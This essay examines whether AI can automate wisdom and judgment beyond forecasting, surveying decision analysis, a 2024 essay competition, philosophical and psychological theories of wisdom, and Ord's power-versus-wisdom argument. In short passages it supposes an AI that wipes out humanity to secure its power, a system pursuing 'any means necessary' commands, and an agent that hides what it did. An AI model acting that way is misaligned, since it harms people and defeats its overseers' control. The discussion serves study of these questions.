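# Automating wisdom and judgment beyond prediction

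## What it means to automate judgment

Automating judgment means handing some or all of the thinking behind a decision to a computer system. AI systems are already good at estimating how likely an event is, which is one part of this thinking. Researchers have more recently begun to study whether AI can also help with the rest, such as working out which question to ask or what matters most in the answer. They disagree about how to study this, and some doubt that all of it is worth attempting. An "AI adviser" is any AI system that helps a person or an institution decide.

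### The parts of a decision

Suppose a health minister has to decide whether to fund a laboratory's proposal to alter bird flu viruses to learn which mutations would let them spread among people. The results might help vaccine makers prepare earlier for the next pandemic, but an altered virus might also escape and cause one.

The minister first has to settle what the decision is about. Her officials may present it as whether to approve one grant application. It could also be about how the country should prepare for influenza, with this grant as a small part, or about which experiments the state should permit at all. Each framing brings different options. If the question is preparedness, she can also spend the money on vaccine factories, fund similar work on a weakened virus, or wait a year for a safety review. For every option, she needs to list the possible outcomes, such as a useful finding,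 no finding, an infected technician, or a published method that somebody else misuses.

Forecasting can start only at this point. The minister needs to estimate how likely an infection at the laboratory is within five years, and how likely the work is to speed up a vaccine. She also has to decide, based on her values, how much earlier a vaccine would have to arrive to justify a small chance of catastrophe, and whether a risk to people who never agreed to it counts for more than a risk to laboratory staff. She then has to put all this together and choose. Whether her choice takes effect depends on the finance ministry, parliament and the laboratory. An adviser would also need the minister to listen first.

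Decision analysts, who advise firms and governments on hard choices, break decisions down in much the same way. *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, a chapter from a 2016 handbook by Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, lists six elements: the frame, the alternatives, information, values and tradeoffs, reasoning, and commitment to action. Alternatives are what the decision-maker can do, information is what she knows or believes but cannot control, and values are what she hopes to achieve. Reasoning combines those three into a choice. A forecast is only part of the information, because the minister also needs to understand how influenza spreads and how the laboratory contains it.

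Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) compares the six elements to a chain and holds that a decision is no better than its weakest link. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a good list of options can make up for a vague forecast if one option is safe whatever happens. But it does explain why a more precise estimate of the accident rate may do little to help a minister whose officials never mentioned the weakened virus.

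The same tradition separates the quality of a decision from its outcome. According to *Decision Quality*, from the McCombs School of Business, a good decision depends on what went into it. A minister who funds the research for bad reasons and gets a vaccine has therefore been lucky. This distinction is sensible, but it makes an adviser harder to grade than a forecaster.

### What a forecast supplies

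A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a stated date, such as a 2 per cent chance that a worker at the laboratory catches the virus before 2032. A single forecast is hard to fault whatever happens, but anyone can check the calibration of a forecaster who has made many. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of x per cent happen x per cent of the time, so about twenty of a thousand events given 2 per cent should occur. Good calibration does not by itself make forecasts useful. Someone who assigned the national average accident rate to every laboratory in the country could be perfectly calibrated and would tell the minister nothing about this one.

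The new automated forecasters run on large language models. A language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some of the strongest systems combine models from several firms, which investigate different parts of a question, assemble the data and debate the answer. In September 2026, an AI system won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting platform. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

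A comparison with professionals shows a similar but slightly less dramatic result. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points in the same kind of comparison. On tournament questions, then, bots have quickly become roughly as accurate as very good human forecasters.

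In a forecasting tournament, though, somebody else has already decided which questions are worth asking and written down the possible answers. The minister's questions also tend to be conditional, such as how the chance of a pandemic would change if she paid for the research. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people consulted for the post expected gradual improvement. Even if that gap closes, someone else will still have to supply the framing, the options and the values.

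### The 2024 essay competition

Much of the recent discussion of those other parts goes back to an essay competition. *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) invited entries on 16 April 2024 on behalf of Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Cotton-Barratt trained as a mathematician and had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

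His case for the competition began with the idea that the world's direction depends on people's choices, which depend on the best thinking available to them. Advanced AI will create many new, high-stakes situations in which experience is a poor guide. How well people handle these situations will depend in part on how much good human thinking goes into them. At some point, he argued, it will probably depend crucially on the quality, reliability and spread of automated thinking. He therefore proposed the area as a target for "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

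Cotton-Barratt feared a world in which smart actions are easier to automate than wise ones. He partly accepted the objection that AI companies will build wisdom anyway, like any other capability, as their systems improve. He thought strong performance probably does require systems much more capable than those of 2024. But a system's capacity for wisdom might keep up with its general ability or lag behind it, and he asked entrants to analyse the possibility that it would lag.

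By wisdom he meant something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". His example of the opposite is a plan whose clever steps each follow well from the one before, but which drifts from its purpose and ends in actions that conflict with the original goal. The minister's programme could fail in this way. It starts as an effort to prevent pandemics. That requires knowing which viruses are dangerous, which requires experiments. The experiments give clearer results with more transmissible strains, and after several years the programme's main product is a stock of viruses more dangerous than any in nature. This could happen even if officials consulted a forecaster at every step and the forecaster answered every question correctly.

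Cotton-Barratt also counted as wisdom the ability to notice that an old ontology, the set of categories people use to describe a situation, contains a faulty assumption. For example, an official who sorts every proposal into "research" or "weapons" has no category for research that would work as a weapon.

This definition identifies wisdom by what it prevents and leaves open what it consists of, which suited a competition whose organiser wanted entrants to propose answers. It also doesn't specify whose standard determines what counts as an error, which matters for one of his examples below.

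The announcement uses "philosophy" to mean trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. A forecaster learns within months whether an event happened, and a developer can use thousands of such results to improve a system. The minister, by contrast, will never find out whether she gave the right weight to the people who had not agreed to the risk.

Four worries lay behind the competition:

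- **Unwise human actions.** People do things that they later regret and that an observer could have predicted they would regret. Trusted advice might lower the rate of such errors, above all where the situation is new.
- **Human philosophical errors.** Some decisions rest on a philosophical view, and the view may be wrong. Cotton-Barratt's example is the consciousness and rights of AI systems.
- **Unwise AI actions.** A system with the power to act might do rare but enormous damage. He imagined one that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishes it had not.
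- **AI philosophical errors.** If superintelligent systems in effect ran the world, their philosophical positions would have consequences. His example is acausal trade, a supposed form of bargaining between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its reasoning about what the other would do. Engaging in it if it makes no sense, or refusing if it does, could be a very large mistake.

He declined to rank the four because he thought too few people had explored the area for anyone to be confident. The example of the regretful machine shows the limits of the working definition, which doesn't require good aims. The machine was unwise because it came to regret what it did. A machine that wanted humanity gone, and never stopped wanting it, would have made no error by its own standards, and greater wisdom in this sense would only make it better at achieving its goal.

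The competition drew 90 entries, and the organisers thought only one was obviously the unaided work of a language model. The original schedule included 10,000 dollars for a single winner and a prize for the best essay in each of four categories. But the judges agreed more readily on which four essays were best than on their order, and they found that the categories did not fit the entries. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, they gave 7,000 dollars to Rudolf Laine, 6,000 to Thane Ruthenis, 4,000 to Chris Leong and 3,000 to Gabriel Recchia, and awarded ten further prizes of 500 dollars each. The prizes totalled 25,000 dollars. AI Impacts published the winning essays in October 2024.

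The judges were grateful but not easily satisfied. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for scientific reasoning, wrote that "this area really needs a lot of work". He thought that work in the area should ideally advance understanding of the concepts involved, follow good epistemic practice and reason soundly, and connect to experiments, observations or working systems. He estimated that the average essay had about one to one and a half of these three features. Because different essays had different features, he didn't think the subject itself prevented an essay from having all three, and he suggested that anyone could develop an existing essay where it was lacking. He also noticed that no entry seemed to directly address some of the best questions in the announcement, many of which were about which research to start early and which institutions should do it.

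Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, had expected grand theories of how to automate philosophy to be extremely hard to find, and the entries strengthened that view. He became more hopeful about narrower work, such as datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning in existing models. He had been somewhat sceptical about automating wisdom but came to think it deserved more effort than it was getting. Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AI systems make decisions, had reservations about highly conceptual essays, including the two that won the most money, because they are far from having any practical effect.

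David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, drew a distinction that applies to all the entries, between wanting AI to improve human thinking and wanting the AI itself to be wise and reach conclusions on people's behalf. A system that maps the arguments in a debate can help a reader without being wise itself. After reading the entries, Manley was more optimistic that wise AI is possible but also more hesitant about wanting it, since people often associate wisdom with insight that nobody can explain. He would rather have a machine whose whole chain of reasoning a person can inspect. If an adviser tells the minister to refuse the grant and cannot show why, she has only a hunch from a source with no track record on such questions.

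### Work since the competition

Cognitive scientists took up the subject at about the same time. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for solving problems that analytic techniques cannot. They argue that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition, which means managing one's own strategies and includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge.

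Cotton-Barratt continued this work at Forethought, a research organisation, where his author page lists nine articles from March 2025 to April 2026, all co-written. Forethought has published a series of designs for near-term AI tools to help people reason and coordinate. Its *Design sketches* (2026) includes forecasts on request, as easy to get as a web search, and tools for exploring what might follow from a course of action. These designs are proposals, and their value depends on whether anyone builds and tests them.

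The AI laboratory Anthropic has made wisdom an explicit aim of training. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character the company intends for its Claude models, attributes unsafe or unhelpful behaviour to bad values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Anthropic generally prefers cultivated judgment to strict rules because rules fail in unforeseen situations, though it accepts that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where an error would do too much harm. Both of Manley's goals appear in the document, since Anthropic wants Claude to be wise and also wants AI to help people "see more wisely and truly by their own lights". The company warns that Claude's behaviour may not match these intentions.

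Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks about moral character with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than fifteen religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and when the researchers built it into the model's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic has not published the figures, and its researchers had not yet worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause to call the tool.

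## Accounts of wisdom that proposals for AI draw on

Cotton-Barratt's working definition gives an engineer little idea of what to build. People who propose wise AI have therefore drawn on philosophy and psychology, and two winners of his competition wrote their own accounts of wisdom. These accounts overlap, but each would lead a developer to build a different adviser.

### Humility and practical judgment

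In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. Socrates doesn't think he is wise, so he questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they all claim to know things they don't. One possible lesson is that people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) gives several reasons to reject this theory. Many people who think they are not wise are right. Another version of the theory says that wise people don't believe they know the answers to the hardest philosophical questions, but this would count a beginner who admits to knowing none of them as wise. It may also exclude somebody who has found an answer. Finally, a person whom others consult needs some confidence in her own judgment.

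A language model that ended every answer by warning that it lacked wisdom would come close to satisfying the first theory. The warning would be useless, because users would see it whether or not the model knew the answer. An adviser's doubt helps only if it is greater when the adviser knows less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement, in both Chinese and Greek philosophy, that intellectual humility is part of wisdom, but wisdom includes other things too.

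Much of the rest comes from Aristotle. He defined practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself in life as a whole, not only in one part of it such as health. He contrasted it with the theoretical wisdom of thinkers like Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable things but not what was to their own advantage. People need practical wisdom most when virtues conflict, as when it would be courageous to speak up in a meeting but humble to listen. Aristotle thought people learn to judge such cases through long experience of life.

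An adviser of this kind would have to judge particular situations well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who could only name the ultimate good would be no help to a friend who wanted to know what to do next. The philosopher Jason Swartwood compares wisdom with the expertise of firefighters, who combine quick intuition with deliberation. That comparison should encourage engineers, who have become good at training skills. But skills need feedback, as Matt Stichter has discussed, and people have trouble finding out whether they got a moral question right, whereas a firefighter can see whether the fire has gone out.

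Philosophers also disagree about whether wise people have to live well themselves. Stephen Grimm thinks they do, so on his view an AI adviser could be wise only if a machine can have a life that goes well or badly. Dennis Whitcomb imagines a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well but wants only to stay in his room, and says he would still take the man's advice to heart. One reply is that it seems irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try. For someone designing an adviser, though, the man's knowledge of how to live well is what matters.

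### Psychological models

*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson and colleagues, summarises the main models psychologists have used to try to describe wisdom in terms they can study empirically. The Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. The expert knows a lot, for instance about human nature, and has strategies for handling that knowledge that take account of context, uncertainty and the variety of people's values. Language models may already contain much of the knowledge, since their training text includes a lot of writing about people's lives. An AI adviser that fit the Berlin model would also have to find out about the person it was advising, because a 25-year-old who wants to leave a secure job shouldn't get the same answer as a 60-year-old with a sick husband who wants to do so.

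Robert Sternberg's balance theory adds that wisdom aims at the common good. In his view, wise people use their knowledge and skills to that end, and they balance their own interests against those of other people and society, over both the short and the long term. Suppose a father asks an AI adviser how to win a custody dispute. An adviser based on the Berlin account could help him see the dispute from every side and then help him win it. One based on Sternberg's theory would be less obedient, because it would have to consider the interests of the child and the mother, and the effects over the next ten years, even if the father hadn't asked about them.

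Igor Grossmann and colleagues looked for common ground by surveying wisdom researchers. According to Johnson and colleagues, who include Grossmann, the various approaches converge on sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing interests and integrating perspectives, a group of skills they call perspectival metacognition. Ordinary metacognition includes checking one's memory or arithmetic, where there is a right answer. Perspectival metacognition is for problems in which several viewpoints conflict and no common standard ranks them. The aim is to see the situation as clearly as possible, and there may be no single correct answer.

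A survey of researchers can establish what they agree to call wisdom, but not that people with these skills make fewer large errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more fundamental objection from Swartwood, who argues that psychologists are measuring something other than practical wisdom. He also argues that empirical research alone cannot settle what wisdom consists of, because wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to think.

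### Wisdom as managing one's strategies

Johnson and colleagues begin their own account with the purpose of wisdom. People would not need wisdom if every problem had a correct answer and the information needed to find it were available, because they could calculate the answer. They call a problem intractable when such analytic techniques fail, and list several ways this can happen.

Sometimes the goals are unclear. A person's values may be incommensurable, meaning she cannot put them on one scale. Or the choice may be transformative, meaning an outcome would change the preferences she judges it by, as having a child might. In other cases nobody can assign probabilities. It may be impossible to list the outcomes (radical uncertainty), tiny differences at the start may have large effects later (chaos), the underlying process may keep changing (nonstationarity), or the situation may lie far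 outside anyone's experience ("out of distribution" in machine learning). Finally, a best answer may exist but take more computation than anyone has available. A better forecaster might reduce some of these difficulties, but not the ones about goals.

People deal with intractable problems with what the paper calls object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case" that need little information. Heuristics often work well because they focus on what is most relevant, so people who use them are less likely to mistake accidents of past cases for general patterns. In narrative thinking, a person uses causal knowledge and analogies to build a story about the situation. One of the paper's characters, a political consultant named Ron, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused it.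 Other strategies are formal procedures, such as the risk scores that doctors calculate for heart patients.

People have too many strategies, and even good ones can conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. A wise person therefore also needs ways to control the strategies, and Johnson and colleagues describe three. Input seeking gathers the information a strategy depends on, as when Ron checks the facts behind his scenarios. Conflict resolution picks the strategy that suits the situation. Outcome monitoring checks whether the result makes sense. For example, Willa, a mother whose children are quarrelling over money, would normally tell them to compromise for the sake of the family, but she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

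Six perspectival skills make this control possible. Three mainly concern knowledge:

- intellectual humility, which is awareness of what one does and doesn't know;
- scenario flexibility, which means considering the different ways events could unfold;
- context adaptability, which means noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others.

The other three concern people:

- epistemic deference, a willingness to defer to someone else's expertise;
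- perspective seeking, which means drawing on several points of view;
- viewpoint balancing, which means recognising conflicting interests and integrating them.

The paper's fullest example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she doesn't understand. Humility lets her recognise this, so she sees that her usual strategies don't fit. She then seeks another perspective by consulting a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Before deferring to him, she uses context adaptability to consider whether something unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant.

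An AI adviser in Daphne's place could fail at any of these steps, and failing at the first would prevent the rest, because a model that invents a confident diagnosis has no reason to ask for the colleague's notes. Johnson and colleagues claim that current AI is weak at metacognition, citing studies in which language models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Johnson and colleagues expect an AI with better metacognition to be more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer, and they suggest ways to train and test it. But theirs is an opinion article, and its case for these benefits rests mostly on an analogy with people.

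The six skills can also conflict, as heuristics do, and Johnson and colleagues don't explain how to resolve these conflicts. A doctor who always defers to colleagues is as unwise as one who never does, but they give no rule for how much to defer, and there may not be one if the problem is intractable.

### Stored experience

Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize in the essay competition, based his account of wisdom on the distinction in machine learning between direct and amortised optimisation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, explains the distinction. A direct optimiser that faces a situation x works out a score R(x, a) for each possible action a and takes the action with the highest score. An amortised optimiser has already fitted a function f to many past cases, so it returns f(x) without a new search. A chess player optimises directly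 when working through the possible moves, and relies on amortised optimisation when recognising the position and knowing what usually works there.

According to AI Impacts's summary of the essay, Laine held that a lot of wisdom comes from the amortised kind, which in humans includes written knowledge and customs that have evolved over generations. He argued that stored experience matters more when the world changes slowly. AI will probably reduce its importance by speeding up change, but is unlikely to make it irrelevant. A simple calculation shows why. If the amount of fresh thinking in the world grows at a rate g a year and old results lose their relevance at a rate d a year, the stock of results that are still relevant settles at 1/(g + d) years' worth of current thinking. With d at 2 per cent and no growth, the stock equals 50 years of current thinking. It falls to 20 years with growth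 of 3 per cent, and to about three years with growth of 30 per cent.

Language models are products of amortised optimisation, although people can also use them to search for new solutions. On Laine's account, they should be good at distilling long experience into advice and weakest where experience is a poor guide, which is where Cotton-Barratt was most worried. Laine also thought AI would have difficulty correcting the strategic error of starting with the wrong paradigm.

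David Manley, one of the judges, objected to connecting amortised optimisation with wisdom. In comments that AI Impacts published on an earlier, bolder version of the essay, he argued that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. At best, an arrow-maker knows that many generations have refined the method and that she is unlikely to do better by starting over, while at worst people copy a harmful custom out of superstition. Both cases involve amortised optimisation, so it can't be what separates wise from unwise. Manley thought the difference was whether people have good, explicit reasons to rely on the practice. He added that selection often favours things that benefit nobody, such as ideas that survive only because they spread well.

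People often follow good customs without knowing why they work, and Manley's standard allows this if they have a reason to trust the custom. Some traditional ways of preparing cassava remove a slow-acting poison, and a cook who dropped every step she couldn't explain might harm her family years later. She doesn't need to know the chemistry, because the custom's long survival among healthy people gives her a reason to trust it. An AI adviser that passed on the custom would similarly need to know where it came from and whether conditions had changed. Oscar Delaney, another entrant, went further than Manley by treating wisdom as essentially intuitive, and gave this as a reason not to aim for it in AI.

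### Predicting where a way of thinking leads

Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines wisdom as heuristics about other heuristics. In one of its examples, a reader with an early appointment is absorbed in a book at one in the morning. She reasons that another chapter will mean only fifteen minutes less sleep, which makes no real difference, so she reads on. She reasons the same way after each chapter until it is 6:40. A week later, the same argument occurs to her in the same situation. If she is wise, she remembers what happened the last time she trusted it and goes to bed.

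Her first heuristic goes from an outcome she wants (E) to an action that should bring it about (A). Ruthenis writes such a heuristic as E → A. The wise heuristic takes the first heuristic as its input and predicts the actual outcome of using it, so he writes it as (E → A) → E. He presents the notation as tentative and has doubts about the matching formula for people who draw conclusions from observations.

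The same pattern appears in cases with higher stakes. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one and using the organs, but if doctors did this, frightened people would avoid hospitals and more would suffer in the end. Or suppose a pacifist can earn a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 per cent more willing to kill. He reasons that he could take ten, still be unwilling to kill, and give the ten million to charity. But ten pills will have changed him by the time he decides about the eleventh, and he may then think twenty is acceptable.

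Ruthenis agrees with Laine that people usually store wisdom as instincts and social norms. Unlike Laine, he doesn't think it has to come from experience. He thinks someone with enough effort and computing power could derive it from a good model of the domain, so he expects highly capable AI systems to become wise quickly even in areas where they have little or no practice. Whether an AI adviser can be wise about unprecedented situations depends largely on which of them is right.

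Manley thought this analysis drew finer distinctions than Laine's. It helps to explain why GPT-1, an early language model that consists of stored optimisation, isn't wise. But in the comments that AI Impacts published, he said that Ruthenis had described one thing wise people characteristically do, not wisdom itself. This seems right, because someone who knows what to say to a grieving friend is wise in an ordinary sense, and predicting the results of a policy is at most a small part of that wisdom.

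Ruthenis also defines philosophy as the process of finding new ontologies that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. He borrows a test from the researcher John Wentworth, under which an ontology is good if, once you know its concepts, learning about some details of a system tells you almost nothing more about any other detail. For example, if you know a spinning gear's speed and material, studying the rest of the gear tells you little more about any one fragment. Manley objected that physicists also look for ontologies when they ask whether the world is made of strings. He thinks philosophers of physics begin where no possible evidence could decide between the candidate ontologies.

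### The accounts applied to one decision

Suppose a committee of virologists recommends that the health minister from the earlier example fund the proposal to alter bird flu viruses. The committee has recommended nearly every previous application, and it estimates the chance of an escape at 0.2 per cent a year.

An adviser that relied on stored experience would tend to recommend approval, because the committee's procedures draw on decades of practice and have worked. Manley's objection applies because the committee may have dealt mostly with viruses that nobody had made more transmissible. An adviser built to Ruthenis's definition would evaluate what would happen if every minister reasoned this way. One laboratory running for ten years has about a 2 per cent chance of an escape. If a hundred ministers each accept that risk for one laboratory, and the risks are independent, the chance of at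 least one escape is about 86 per cent. A minister who considers only whether to fund this laboratory would not calculate that combined risk.

An adviser based on Sternberg's theory would speak up for people abroad, who would catch the virus but have no vote in the minister's country. One based on the Berlin model would also use knowledge of how people behave. It would point out that technicians who fear for their jobs may hide small accidents, so the committee's estimate is probably too low. An adviser that followed Johnson and colleagues would notice that "trust the experts" and "avoid the worst case" lead to opposite decisions. It would then consider the limits of the virologists' expertise, since they know about viruses but not necessarily about how much risk strangers should bear, and they may depend on this kind of funding. It would suggest consulting biosafety engineers and public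 health officials from neighbouring countries before the minister decides.

An AI with only Socratic humility would state that the 0.2 per cent figure is uncertain, which would barely help the minister. Aristotle's practical wisdom would help her more, but it includes no procedure that a developer could copy. Of the other accounts, Sternberg's theory favours a particular answer most strongly, because it contains a view about whose interests count. The account by Johnson and colleagues is easier for people with different values to accept, but it may leave the minister with a much better discussion and no recommendation.

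### Wisdom and good aims

Aristotle thought no one could be practically wise without being good, and the Stoics agreed. Whitcomb thinks a deeply evil person could be wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards the older view, on the grounds that wisdom is among the highest human virtues and that people should not confuse it with cleverness.

That might settle how to use the word, but a developer needs to know whether the abilities can exist without the goodness. At least some clearly can. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse says that one mark of wise people is that they can tell when someone is hurt or frightened behind a smile. A confidence trickster needs the same ability. He may also be good at imagining scenarios, know the limits of his knowledge and understand how other people's interests differ from his own.

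Most psychological models nevertheless treat concern for others as a central part of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues suggest that even a selfish person might develop it, because caring about the common good often benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect. If a trader gains 2 by cheating a partner once and then loses 1 in each later deal, the trader comes out ahead only if fewer than two deals remain. The argument is sound for people who need each other, but this incentive gives much less protection against an agent that expects no further deals, can hide what it did, or is too powerful for others to punish.

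Johnson and colleagues also report that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and speculate that wise AI might be too. Among humans, the two traits may go together because of things an AI system might not have, such as a childhood among other people or the capacity for guilt. Johnson and colleagues also say that AI wisdom could differ sharply from human wisdom, partly because human metacognition evolved to save scarce mental effort and machines have more computation available.

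Ruthenis separates wisdom from aims more completely. He sees wisdom as an extra technique for making correct plans, so any sufficiently capable system has a reason to acquire it, whatever its aims. Suppose designers build such a system to follow the surface meaning of commands, and its operators tell it to make as much money as possible by any means necessary. The system would work out wisely what the command means and how to carry it out, but it would not consider whether a wiser operator would have given the command unless its designers had built it to do so.

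A system ordered to end world hunger could carry out the plan its operator has in mind, warn that a sudden global operation might alarm governments and give the operator a chance to stop, or refuse to act until the operator understood the issues better. Ruthenis regards all three as possible readings of "do what I mean". Designers therefore have to decide separately how far an adviser should question its user.

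If wisdom does not require good aims, the worry about a machine with a permanent goal of eliminating humanity extends to users with bad aims. An adviser that faithfully serves anyone would help a dictator avoid the blunders that might have ended his rule. Even after showing that a system is humble and good at taking other perspectives, a developer therefore still has to find out what its goals are and decide whom it should serve.

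Johnson and colleagues partly resist this conclusion. They propose giving AI wise strategies instead of the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. One strategy is a bias towards inaction, in which the AI holds back if an action risks harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but it still depends on a value, because it works only if the system treats harm to other people as a reason to stop.

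## The argument that humanity's power grows faster than its wisdom

Cotton-Barratt feared that clever actions would prove easier to automate than wise ones. This fear is a recent version of an argument, about a century old, that people gain the power to do harm faster than the judgment to control it. If the argument is right, anything that improves judgment, including AI advisers, could be very valuable.

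### From Russell to Ord

Bertrand Russell made the argument in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. He compared people in industrial societies to dogs, which overeat when food is plentiful because they inherit an appetite that suited hungry wolves. People, he argued, similarly inherit instincts of power and rivalry, and science has given them far more effective ways to act on these. He thought science threatened to destroy civilisation because it had made people stronger without making them kinder or more self-controlled.

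In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), quoted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell described a race between "human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, he gave the example of a medical researcher too busy to think about anything outside medicine, whose discoveries save so many infants that the most populous countries run short of food. He concluded that every gain in skill makes wisdom more necessary, because skill helps people achieve foolish purposes as well as good ones. In a manifesto excerpted in The Marginalian (2019), Russell and Albert Einstein told the nuclear powers to learn to think in a new way, since no steps could lead to military victory any longer.

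The astronomer Carl Sagan took up the theme in the 1980s, after he and his colleagues realised that soot from burning cities might block sunlight for years and cause mass starvation. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Sagan warned that humanity would destroy itself if it kept accumulating power without wisdom, and said that people would have to change their institutions as well as themselves to survive. Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

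In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) explains why a gap between power and wisdom matters more than it used to. He points out that people have usually become wise by making mistakes. They invented fire and later fire extinguishers, then cars and later seat belts. Wisdom could lag behind power because it would catch up in time. With nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, people may have to get things right the first time.

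Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the fullest modern statement of this argument. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020), he describes how each generation inherited innovations and added its own, until in 1945 humanity became able to threaten its own survival. He says wisdom has meanwhile grown "only falteringly, if at all".

Put together, the argument has four premises:

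1. Destructive power accumulates, because people keep old technologies and add new ones.
2. Judgment about how to use this power improves slowly.
3. Power eventually reaches a level at which people can make an error too large to recover or learn from.
4. Better judgment would make such errors less likely, and a lasting improvement would lower the risk in every later century.

In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord advises against trying to slow technology down, though a reader could accept the first three premises and favor doing so. If one country holds back, others may continue developing the technology and create a similar risk. He also thinks the few people who work on these problems would mostly annoy those they hoped to persuade. He concludes that improving wisdom is the only realistic way forward.

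### What a lasting improvement is worth

Ord also devised a simple model of the value at stake, which the philosopher David Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward* (2023). It concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some other catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. For simplicity, the model includes only extinction. It assumes that the risk is the same in every century, r, and that every century humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

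V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Ord puts the risk this century at about one in six. If it stayed at that level, humanity could expect five more centuries.

A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, with no effect on later centuries, raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, which add up to v/r. The policy is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. The r cancels because a higher risk gives the policy more risk to prevent but also lowers the expected value of the future. Halving the risk for one century is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at one in six or one in six hundred.

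A permanent reduction is worth much more. If the risk falls from 1/6 to 1/12 in every century, the expected number of further centuries rises from 5 to 11. That gain of six centuries is twelve times the gain from halving the risk for this century alone.

This makes better judgment attractive. Many safety measures deal with one danger for a limited time. A stockpile of influenza vaccine, for example, eventually expires and doesn't protect against future weapons. But if a health ministry finds a better way to decide which experiments to fund, it can apply the same method to future technologies and teach it to new officials.

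The improvement has to last, though. According to Thorstad, even removing all risk for N centuries adds only N times v. In this model, an advisory system that governments used well for a century and then abandoned would add at most the value of one extra century.

The model also leaves out that risk should rise if power keeps growing while judgment stays the same. If the risk doubled every century, from 1/6 to 1/3 to 2/3, and catastrophe were certain in the fourth, humanity could expect only about 1.6 further centuries. A single improvement in judgment that halved the risk in every century would delay this sequence by one century, raising the expected number to about 2.4. Wisdom would have to keep growing to raise it further. AI advisers might help, since they could improve along with the technologies that create the danger, but only if their judgment keeps pace with their other abilities.

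### Whether wisdom has lagged behind

Engineers can measure a bomb's power in tons of TNT, but wisdom has no unit, so the claim that power has grown faster can't be a comparison of two measured quantities. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord defines humanity's wisdom as its ability to make wise decisions about its own future. He calls humanity impatient and imprudent, like an adolescent who risks the rest of his life for the next few hours. If the whole future of the species were one person's life, he says, a politician who thinks two elections ahead would be planning for about eight hours. This may show that politicians are short-sighted, but it doesn't show whether they have become more or less so in the past hundred years.

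One way around the problem is to look at risk directly. If natural dangers such as asteroids had carried even a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries of human history would have been about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be very low. Ord estimates that the total risk was about 1 per cent in the last century and is about 17 per cent in this one. If so, wisdom has failed to keep up with power, however the two are measured. But both estimates are his own judgments, and he accepts that nobody can calculate such risks precisely.

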